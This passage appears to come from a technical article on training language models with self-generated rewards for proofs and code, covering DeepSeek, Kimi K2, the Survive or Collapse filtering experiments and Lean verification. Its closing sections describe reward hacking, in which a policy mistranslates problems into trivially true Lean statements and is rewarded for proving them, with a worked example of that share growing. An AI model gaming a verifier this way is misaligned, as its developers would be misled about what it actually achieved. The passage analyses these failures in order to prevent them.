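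DeepSeek's reward avoids this loop in another way. A blank proof that the generator correctly scores 0 earns 0.24. A real attempt with a small chance $q$ of being correct, which the generator also scores 0, earns $0.76q + 0.24(1-q)$ on average. This exceeds 0.24 for any $q$ above zero, but only because the proof has a larger weight (0.76) than the assessment (0.24). If the weights were reversed, a blank proof would earn more than a real attempt at a hard problem.

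Singh and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better by comparing two than by scoring one at a time. On one programming problem, a model scoring solutions separately gave 12 out of 16 the top mark, although only 4 were correct. Choosing by comparison instead of by separate scores raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 10 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that compares solutions can't give them all full marks, but it can still prefer the more persuasive of two wrong ones.

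### Self-judging in large models

DeepSeek's next generation of models used the same weights to generate answers and to judge them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), rules or test cases provide the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. Written grading criteria and a small, varied set of human annotations guide its judgments.

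DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no measurements of the judge and doesn't say whether it graded any mathematics. DeepSeek's annotations could serve the same purpose as the labelled examples that helped Dash and colleagues keep a much smaller shared-weight judge useful. DeepSeek's strong final models show that the method can work at scale, but not how often the judge was wrong or whether it drifted.

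Yang and colleagues report that Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses explicit evaluation criteria when it updates its policy. A judge can use such criteria to know what to look for. But the hard part of judging a proof is usually deciding whether a step follows, and a criterion like "every step must follow" doesn't make that easier.

### Filtering the problems instead of fixing the reward

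A self-training system may also write its own problems, and a bad problem can undermine even a correct reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. A filter accepted a program only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. The reward for a prediction depended either on whether it matched the true output or, as in EMPO, on the share of the model's other predictions that agreed with it. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language whose programs always have exactly one output.

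| Filter | Reward for predictions | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | below 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on. Without it, every Python training run collapsed, even those that rewarded correct answers, because the model filled its training set with programs whose output changes from one execution to the next. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the problems matters more for stability than improving the reward.

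Results from the artificial language limit that conclusion. Its programs can't have ambiguous outputs, and true rewards prevented collapse there without any filter, but rewarding agreement did not. The filter also uses information from outside the model, because it runs each program to find out whether the problem has an answer. Having only problems with definite answers isn't always enough either, since majority-vote training collapsed on the DAPO problems, which all have them. By the end of the Python runs, fewer than 1% of the model's new programs were entering the training set, so the model mostly practised on old ones. That may have helped, since training on small sets of problems tends to be stable.

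A leaky filter can do damage that test accuracy barely shows. When the filter admitted 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter admitted 20% of the bad programs, but it was 0.4% at 40%. A team that watched only test scores would have had little warning. In another run, the model trained for 150 steps with a strict filter before the 5% leak began, and its accuracy then fell to 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without the leak. Oddly, this late leak did more harm than one present from the start, so chance probably played some part.

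For proofs, the corresponding filter would remove statements that are false or unclear. DeepSeekMath-V2 mostly avoids the issue because people wrote its contest problems. A system that invents its own theorems would have to decide which ones are worth trying to prove, and a language model could make the same kinds of mistakes in choosing theorems as in grading proofs.

### Proof checkers

The most reliable grader for a proof is a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean shares no weights with the policy, so training can't loosen its checks, and a persuasive style has no effect on it. However, the model has to write every step in full detail. This was once a severe handicap but is now much less of one. Shao and colleagues note that the formal system Seed-Prover also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

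*DeepSeek-V4* combines self-grading with formal verification. The model first writes solutions in ordinary language and discards those that fail its own checks. An agent then uses the remaining solutions as a guide to prove the corresponding statement in Lean, and the result counts only if a strict checker called Comparator accepts the proof. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam this way. Using a self-trained judge to filter solutions is much safer than using it to supply the reward, because its mistakes can waste time or lose a good idea but can't get a wrong proof accepted.

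Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a problem about whole numbers between 1 and 10 is mistranslated as one about whole numbers that are both below 1 and above 10. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula can hold in Lean but fail in ordinary arithmetic.

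For a contest with 12 problems, people can check the formal statements by hand. Reward hacking is a greater risk if the policy translates thousands of problems itself and earns a reward whenever Lean accepts a proof, even if Lean checks every proof correctly. Suppose the policy translates 90% of problems faithfully and proves a fifth of those, but mistranslates the other 10% into trivial statements and proves them all. More than a third of its rewards then come from proofs of the trivial statements. One ideal update with $\beta = 1$ raises the share of trivial translations from 10% to 18%, and further updates raise it again.

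Preventing it requires comparing each formal statement with the original problem. If a language model does this, training still relies on self-grading, but to a lesser extent. Comparing two short statements should be easier than checking a long proof, but the model would still need testing on translations that experts had marked as faithful or unfaithful.
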